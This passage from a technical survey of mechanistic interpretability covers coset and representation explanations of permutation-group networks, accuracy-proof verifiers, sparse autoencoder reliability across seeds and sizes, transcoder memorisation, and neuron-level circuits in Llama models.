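This is consistent with the claim that neurons use irreducible representations, because Chughtai and colleagues allowed a neuron's weights to be any combination of a representation's matrix entries, and weights that are constant on cosets can be one such combination. But cosets alone don't explain why trained neurons don't mix the standard representation with a constant. If we added 1 to every value of L in the five-coset neuron and subtracted 1 from every value of R, both parts would still be constant on cosets and their sum would be the same, but each would now contain such a mixture.

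### The structure behind both patterns

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* and proposed a structure that accounts for both observations. They define a ρ-set as a set of vectors that every matrix of a representation ρ permutes. The three corners of the triangle are an example. For S5 and the standard representation, the smallest ρ-set consists of the five evenly spaced corners v₁ to v₅ in four dimensions. If g sends the card from place 5 to place j, then ρ(g) moves v₅ to vⱼ.

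For a fixed vector q, we can give each permutation g the weight qᵀρ(g)v₅. This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so it uses only one irreducible representation. It also depends only on where g sends one card, so it is constant on cosets. We get the five-coset neuron above by choosing q so that its products with v₁ to v₅ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The five corners sum to zero, so these products must also sum to zero, which rules out the added constant.

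Wu and colleagues also state the converse, which needs an extra condition to be true in general. They say that if a neuron's weights for one input are constant on cosets and use a single irreducible representation, the weights must have this form. A counterexample is the sum qᵀρ(g)v₄ + rᵀρ(g)v₅, where q and r point along different lines. It uses only the standard representation and is constant on the cosets of the subgroup that leaves places 4 and 5 alone, but no single pair of vectors can produce it. The converse holds if the weights' matrix of coefficients also has rank one, which means that a single pair of vectors is enough. Wu and colleagues found separately that trained neurons approximately meet the rank-one condition, so the result still applies to them.

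The more important gap in both earlier accounts was how the neurons work together. In the networks that fit the new explanation, there is a neuron, or a small group of neurons, for each of the 25 pairs (i, j) of corners, and they all share the same q. Each pair adds the following to the score of an answer c:

−(v_iᵀρ(c)v_j) · ReLU[v_iᵀρ(a)q − qᵀρ(b)v_j]

The five-coset neuron is the one with i = 1 and j = 5. If the corners have length 1, an active neuron lowers the score of every answer in its coset by the size of its activation and raises every other answer's score by a quarter of that amount. No active neuron lowers the right answer's score, because any neuron whose coset contains the right answer is inactive. With the values of q from the example, the right answer scores 10 for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, while the best wrong answer scores 7.5.

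Each neuron in this circuit only compares a number that depends on a with a number that depends on b, and none multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b). The scores also aren't exactly traces. All answers with just two cards in the wrong places have the same trace, but in the example their scores range from 0 to 7.5, depending on which two cards are misplaced. This may be part of the 15% of the variance that the two traces left unexplained.

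The new circuit also explains a puzzling result from the earlier work. When Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5, the standard representation appeared much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both use 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation but ten for the product, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the product.

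### Turning an explanation into a proof

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Wu and colleagues used this idea to test the explanations. They wrote programs, called verifiers, that take a network's weights and an explanation of them and return a lower limit on the network's accuracy. This limit must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a verifier may have to return 0%.

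A verifier first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the right answer's lead in that network, and how much of the lead the real network could lose because its weights differ slightly. If some of the lead is certain to remain, the real network must be right on that input. In the example, the right answer leads by 2.5. If every real score is within 1 of its ideal value, the lead can shrink by at most 2, so the right answer still leads by at least 0.5.

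The proof is compact if checking it takes less work than running the network on every input pair. In the ρ-set circuit, the right answer leads by the same margin on every pair, so the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once. It still has to calculate the possible loss for each pair, but this takes less computation than calculating all 120 scores.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The coset verifier gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network. The ρ-set verifier guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. Its guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about as many others. Inspection showed that 45 networks did not fit the ρ-set explanation, because either q varied between neurons or some pairs of corners were missing. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

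A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the verifier can produce one only if the real weights are close to weights that follow the explanation. A guarantee of 0% is much harder to interpret. In the coset account, L + R is zero for products in a certain coset, but the account does not specify the size of the sum for other products or the exact readout weights, so the verifier used the worst case for everything left unspecified. The account also omits the readout's bias term, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without one for this test, but the guarantee was still 0%.

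This shows that the coset account is too incomplete to guarantee accuracy, at least with this verifier, but not that any part of it is false. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those that the ρ-set explanation did not fit, had neurons that were constant on cosets and used single representations. They also concede that they may have made stricter assumptions than necessary when they turned the coset account into a verifier, so a better verifier may be possible.

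### The same interventions on addition modulo 53

The coset account had passed its causal tests, so Wu and colleagues checked whether networks trained on a group without useful cosets would pass them too. They repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the identity alone, so the group has no useful cosets.

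| Change | Accuracy, modulo 53 | Loss, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

Every change had an effect in the same direction as in the S5 networks. We can see why by writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. In a complete ρ-set circuit, the x/2 terms cancel when we add up the neurons, and only the absolute values affect the scores. Reversing both signs therefore changes nothing. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles every score, which lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate. The interventions had tested this symmetry, which does not require cosets.

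This shows only that these particular interventions could not distinguish cosets from other mechanisms. Different ones might. The comparison is also harder to interpret if McCracken and colleagues are right that networks with a prime modulus use approximate cosets. The interventions may then have detected something that both kinds of network share, though it could not be the exact subgroups that Stander and colleagues described.

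A more selective test would replace one coset with another inside the network and check whether the answer changes to match. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, did this with recurrent networks that predict the running product of a sequence of permutations, updating a stored state after reading each one. For the 60 even permutations of five objects, they found a three-dimensional part of the state in which the average positions of 20 cosets formed an approximate dodecahedron. They swapped this part between two runs, then gave both runs the same further inputs. Each run's predictions were then consistent with the coset it had received from the other run.

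This is direct evidence for cosets, though it comes from a different architecture and a longer task. It also fits the ρ-set explanation, because one of this group's irreducible representations consists of the rotations of a dodecahedron, which permute its 20 corners. Wu and colleagues had found a similar shape, an icosahedron, in the weights of a one-layer network trained on the same group.

### One space, different directions

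Part of the dispute was about coordinates. Each of the 25 cosets contains the permutations that send a given card to a given place, and can be written as a list of weights that is 1 for those permutations and 0 for all others. These lists span only 17 dimensions, 16 from the standard representation and one for a constant. So "the network uses these cosets" and "the network uses the standard representation" are almost the same claim when they refer to the whole space.

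In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested such spaces by constraining a network's embeddings and output weights to one of them throughout training on S5.

| Allowed space | Dimensions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 120 | 100% |
| Complete 4 × 4 representation | 16 | 100% |
| Half of that representation | 8 | 23.4% |
| Random directions | 16 | 0.8% |
| Coset basis | 5 | 1.7% |
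| Completed coset basis | 17 | 100% |

The failure in five dimensions is compatible with the coset account, because five dimensions can describe the position of only one card, and Stander and colleagues needed all 25 cosets. Once Jeong and colleagues added the missing directions, the network generalised after 150 training steps, compared with a median of 64,050 without any restriction.

But the 17-dimensional space does not determine which directions the individual neurons use. Mixing neurons for different cards would keep their weights in that space, but the weights would no longer be constant on the same few large cosets. Because of the ReLU, the mixing would also change what the network computes. The match between single neurons and cosets is therefore a fact about the trained network, and an analyst who reported only the representation would miss it.

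Training theory explains part of this match. He, Wang and colleagues proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation with coefficients of rank one. Training also aligns the readout coefficients with the product of the two input coefficients, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of using a ReLU and are trained on every pair with an approximate loss. It does not show that a neuron's vectors must be corners of a small ρ-set, so it explains the representations but not the cosets.

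The basis also affects when a network seems to have learned the task. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how many hidden neurons shared the same strongest component as training progressed. On six groups, including S5, this agreement reached a fixed threshold earlier when the components were irreducible representations than when they were ordinary waves over a random ordering of the group. For S5, the result held even when both measurements had to rise by the same amount from their untrained levels. Sivasankar did not measure cosets, so the experiment supports representations over an arbitrary basis but does not test them against cosets.

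Nobody can yet fully predict which representations a network will learn. They varied between random seeds in the networks of Chughtai and colleagues, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which ones a network has learned only after training. Jeong and colleagues narrowed the options for S5 to two by looking for the smallest representations that can distinguish all 120 permutations. All 20 of their unrestricted networks learned the standard representation, and they describe the reason as unknown. A plausible reason is that its circuit needs fewer neurons. But when the researchers shifted the initial weights slightly towards the alternative, all five networks they trained learned that one instead.

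## Do sparse dictionaries find features or create them?

The vocabularies used to explain the permutation network came from group theory. Nobody has a comparable theory of the text that language models process, so researchers often rely on the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the model's activations. Because an SAE produces a dictionary from any activations it receives, several groups have tested how much of the dictionary depends on the model and how much on the SAE's design, size and random starting weights.

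### What the training rewards

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f, usually a much longer one. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder uses these entries as weights on the dictionary's directions, the columns of W_dec, to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. Leask and colleagues call an entry together with its direction a latent, which leaves open whether it corresponds to a feature of the model. Training minimises

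loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on active latents, often the sum of their values, and the analyst chooses its weight λ. TopK SAEs replace this penalty by keeping only the k largest entries of f for each input.

In the two-neuron layer, P produces (1, 1) and Q produces (1, −1). Here are three dictionaries that rebuild both exactly, with the sum of the latents as the penalty:

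| Constant vector b_dec | Latent directions | Penalty per input |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2λ |
| None | u and v | 1.41λ |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | λ |

Training favours u and v if there is no constant vector, but neuron 2's axis if there is one, because the constant accounts for neuron 1. Training a TopK SAE with k = 1 favours neither of these two options, since both need one latent per input, so the result may depend on its starting weights. The network is the same in every row, and the loss doesn't depend on how later layers use the activations.

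The analyst builds assumptions about the model into these formulas before seeing any data. Each latent adds a multiple of one fixed direction, so a feature has to be a direction. By adding the penalty or choosing k, the analyst assumes that few features are active at once. The analyst also sets the number of latents, which limits how many features the model can appear to have.

A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its reconstruction error is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² (*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, 2025). In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced MLP layers, in which many neurons are active at once, with transcoders, which are wider but have few active latents. This makes circuits easier to trace, but the analyst is then studying a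 substitute for the model's computation.

### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one latent for words that start with L, while a larger dictionary may split these words between two latents. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects it by predicting the first letter from the best single latent and then from the best two. Adding the second latent made the prediction much better for L but made little difference for N.

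Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for "starts with L" and a latent for the word "lion". Suppose the model represents these as perpendicular directions l and n, both of length 1, so that "lion" produces the activation l + n. With l and n in the dictionary, two latents must be active for this word, and the penalty is 2λ. If we replace n with the unit vector (l + n)/√2, one latent reconstructs the activation equally well, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ.

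The L latent is now inactive on "lion", although the model still represents the word's first letter. An analyst who looked only at this latent would report an exception that the SAE created. According to *A is for Absorption*, wider and sparser SAEs have higher rates of absorption, so a larger dictionary does not solve the problem.

Sparsity can also merge independent properties into a single latent. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent, even though the network has no "blue square" feature.

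### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent overlaps with latents already in the smaller SAE and has to replace them.

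Latents from the larger dictionary tended to lower the error if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had low similarity to all 768 in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's errors therefore came partly from missing features, not only from describing the same features more coarsely.

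Leask and colleagues tested whether latents can be divided by training another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

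The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence than the incompleteness result. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and like any SAE, it is trained to express its inputs as sparse sums of parts, whether or not the model uses those parts. In its favour, the parts closely resembled the latents of an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. That is sensible for practical use, but it means that the number of features found in a model depends partly on the dictionary size the analyst chose.

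### Geometry built into the encoder

SAEs of the same size can also differ in what they can detect. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that common encoders apply a linear map to x, then move the result to the nearest point in a permitted set. For a ReLU encoder, the set contains all lists without negative entries. For TopK, it contains those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own activation threshold, combines two such steps.

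The permitted set determines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK keeps only the k largest latent activations, which gives the latents' regions more flexible shapes, but it can separate concepts only if they differ in angle. It also assigns k latents to every input, however many dimensions the concept occupies. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality, because each encoder design assumes a particular geometry in the data, and the data's geometry in turn determines which design is suitable.

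They tested the flat boundaries on clusters of points in a plane, each cluster standing for a concept. Some clusters lay close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every point in a cluster and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but never above 0.5 on an inseparable one. For comparison, a latent active on three equally large clusters scores 0.5 for each.

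A second test used five clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both difficulties. Its encoder measures the distance from x to a set of learned points and activates the latents whose points are closest, with no fixed limit on how many latents can be active. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. Its best latents also scored 1 for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did worse on that task.

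SpaDE also assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it split one of the clusters in the plane in two. The experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts. They show that a design can miss concepts with geometry that doesn't fit its assumptions, but not how often a language model's concepts have such geometry. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends the comparison to dictionaries of directions and of points, a contrast that matters most for concepts that lie along a curve.

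### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

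Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds and found that only 42% of latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. When they compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in another SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short strings inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would not have known that it lacked the first latent.

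Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can make SAEs much more consistent. They cite a theorem from dictionary learning under which two dictionaries must be the same, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct sufficiently varied data exactly from k active latents and no two different combinations of at most k active latents give the same sum. After they tuned the settings for consistency, their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents.

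An average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with a low share of matches. If 60% of latents matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80. Song and colleagues' results were better than in this example, with 83% of pairs above 0.58, but the rarest latents averaged only 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Different measures and tuning may explain the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that such differences in design and evaluation complicate general conclusions about SAEs.

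Low consistency does not mean that the latents are false, either. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, an SAE with 160 latents was trained on data with 80 true features. The true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to their matched latents, but two runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could match the same true feature, and different runs learned different ones.

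In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and looked for each latent of one SAE in the other 95, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

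Together, the unstable latents of one SAE spanned roughly the same part of activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, of which 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, so the random seed determined which set each SAE learned, even though the plane itself was in the data.

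This is probably only part of the explanation for GPT-2. Its unstable latents span a space whose effective dimension is around 60% of the whole, so agreement about that space is much less informative than agreement about a plane.

The design of the SAE matters as well, as this selection from Gerasimov and colleagues' results shows:

| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
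|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

More training improves stability up to a point, but 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The choice of k can have a larger effect. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256.

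Gerasimov and colleagues also built more consistent SAEs by pooling latents from several runs, keeping the ones most likely to reappear, and training briefly again. The new SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. This consistency is better evidence for the latents than consistency that comes from restricting the runs, because agreement between runs supports a latent only if the runs could have produced different ones. An analyst could get perfect agreement by using the same seed every time. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed.

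### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If latents reflect what a model has learned, an untrained model should produce worse ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings and others had random ones. In another control, each word received a new random vector every time it occurred.

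A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the latent. Heap and colleagues scored this by AUROC, the probability of ranking a correct example above an incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

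Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may inherit structure from their input. Most words are rare, so text is already sparse. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list and the columns of D are directions, a random weight matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z. An SAE could recover z correctly, and its latents would then describe the text. Heap and colleagues also found that passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to describe sparsely, so the network may add some sparsity too.

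On this account, a good explanation score does not show that the model learned the feature, even though the SAE has not failed. Other measures are better evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few words.

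Gerasimov and colleagues' stability measure also distinguished trained from random networks. When they repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high explanation scores. This is slightly surprising if random networks pass on the sparse structure of text, because SAEs trained with different seeds could then all learn the same directions. A possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 words and word pieces, while the SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so SAEs with different seeds may have covered different words.

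In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with frozen random decoder directions, with frozen random encoder directions, or with decoder directions that had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

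The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the editing score of 0.73 comes from the decoder that could still move. A similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. Decoders that could not move scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. In one design, the fixed decoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE and 79% for the restricted one. But a fixed random dictionary matched an ordinary one at detecting concepts in at least one setting, with a score of 0.70, so that test is weak evidence that the directions are right.

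Korznikov and colleagues also generated data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. The data therefore met the SAEs' main assumptions, and the SAEs had the right number of latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right directions, even when right directions exist. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

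### A transcoder that memorises

The tests so far concern what a model represents, but a transcoder can also be wrong about how the model computes. Olah (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a layer whose mechanism is known exactly. The layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with a pair of ReLUs, ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), as in the pizza procedure.

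Trained on random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these ReLUs. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that responded to p and wrote p as its output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ is a learned weight. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives p·p − b = 3 − 2 = 1, so the ReLU returns 1 and the output is p, which is correct. The input (1, 0, 0, …) gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the latent stays inactive. The original mechanism needs three active latents for p and the new one needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising p. The transcoder also tilted its three ordinary latents so that they no longer responded to p.

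The layer treats p like any other input. If we raise the first coordinate of p from 1 to 1.1, the real layer changes only its first output, giving (1.1, 1, 1, 0, …). The memorising latent computes 3.1 − 2 = 1.1 and multiplies all of p by it, giving (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, …). So even though the transcoder agrees with the true explanation on p, it is incompatible with that explanation rather than a restatement of it in other terms.

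Olah's remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the first three rows and columns of the two tables are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, real layer / memorising latent | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Output 2, real layer / memorising latent | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Output 3, real layer / memorising latent | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

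Olah added the squared difference between the Jacobians, which would be 6 here, to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute for a large model, but one can estimate the difference with much less by comparing their effects on random vectors. With the new term, the memorising latent disappeared, although the three ordinary latents remained slightly tilted.

The remedy may not carry over easily to language models. A transcoder could satisfy the new term with latents that have large weights but are barely active, which would correct the Jacobian while contributing almost nothing to the output. Superposition is another difficulty. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains traces of those other features, which a good transcoder should leave out. Olah therefore does not recommend matching the Jacobian exactly, and describes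 the note as very preliminary.

Olah considers SAEs safer in this respect, because they only provide a basis for what the activations contain. Absorption is a partial exception, since the L latent can mislead an analyst about what the model represents even if the reconstruction is perfect. A transcoder can also stray only so far from the model, because it has to predict the true output of a single layer. But the failure in the toy case needed only a repeated input and a reward for sparsity, and text from the internet contains many repeated passages. Language models probably memorise some of these too, so a latent that responds to a single passage could be accurate. To find out, a researcher could alter the layer's input slightly, as with p, and check whether the real layer responds as the transcoder does.

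## Are individual neurons a better unit than learned features?

Two analysts who train sparse autoencoders on the same model can get different dictionaries, but the model's neurons are the same for both. Researchers nevertheless largely stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis around 2023, and several groups returned to them only in late 2025 and 2026.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

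Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two projects from 2023 in which neurons scored poorly. In one, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the other, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

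Superposition was the leading explanation. If it is correct, an analyst has to separate the overlapping features before studying them, and this was the main argument for learned dictionaries.

But a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. The two-neuron layer has as many dimensions as features, yet neuron 1 has the same value on P and Q because the directions u and v, though perpendicular, don't line up with the neurons. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore evidence of a problem with the neuron basis for that network, but not evidence that the network had more features than dimensions.

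### Circuits of equal size

Arora and colleagues questioned whether earlier work had compared neurons fairly with SAE features. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do". They looked for the smallest circuit that preserved this behavior, using several kinds of unit, and made two changes to the usual method.

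One change was to use the MLP layer's hidden activations, h, as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output, m, which the layer computes by multiplying h by the down-projection matrix and then adds to the residual stream. Of the two, only h has a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on h.

Suppose one hidden neuron has an activation of 2 and the down-projection multiplies it by the vector (1, −1, 1, 1). The layer then outputs (2, −2, 2, 2). A circuit needs one component to describe this in terms of the hidden activations, h, but four in terms of the layer's output, m. In Llama 3.1 8B, where m has 4,096 coordinates, measuring h instead of m made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

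The other change was how they chose the neurons. It would take too long to ablate every neuron separately, so researchers estimate each one's effect from gradients. A common method, integrated gradients, compares an input x with an altered input x′, such as the same sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one:

score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] × average gradient as v moves from v(x′) to v(x)

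Here v is a neuron's activation, and the gradient measures how strongly the preference for the right verb depends on v. The average is noisy in deep models, and Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes to estimate it. They replaced it with RelP, which takes a single gradient in a simplified version of the model. This version holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and part of the activation function constant at their values for the given input. Where the model multiplies two values, RelP also halves the gradient. If x = 2 and y = 3, for example, multiplying each value by its ordinary gradient credits x and y with 6 each, a total of 12, although their product is 6. After halving, each gets 3.

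With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the circuits built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues used the simplified version only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model. They counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two components.

With integrated gradients, neurons had still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, so part of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from the search method. A reported circuit size is the size of the smallest circuit found so far, and a better search could change the comparison again, in either direction.

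Equal sparsity removes one reason for preferring learned features, but it is not a reason for preferring neurons. If circuits in both vocabularies have about 200 components, their sparsity doesn't show which vocabulary the network uses. Arora and colleagues also argue that neurons are more faithful, because an SAE leaves a reconstruction error that nobody can interpret. In their comparison, an SAE circuit could include this error as a component. Neurons have no such error, but neither does any rotation of them, so this is a reason to prefer neurons to SAE features, but not to rotations of the neurons. The better argument for preferring neurons to their rotations is that the nonlinearity acts on the neurons themselves.

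Neurons and learned features may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle. To the extent that they are, a neuron circuit and a transcoder circuit are partly the same explanation with different labels.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A model could name the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling that its capital is Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit with these steps in one model using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

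Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They then chose 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the earlier circuit: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers knew which groups to look for and set aside more than 90% of the neurons. The labels are also imprecise. The description of one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston.

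The interventions are more convincing. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, and for five of the six groups this changed the model's top answer as they expected. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. They also changed the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind, and in most of them they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

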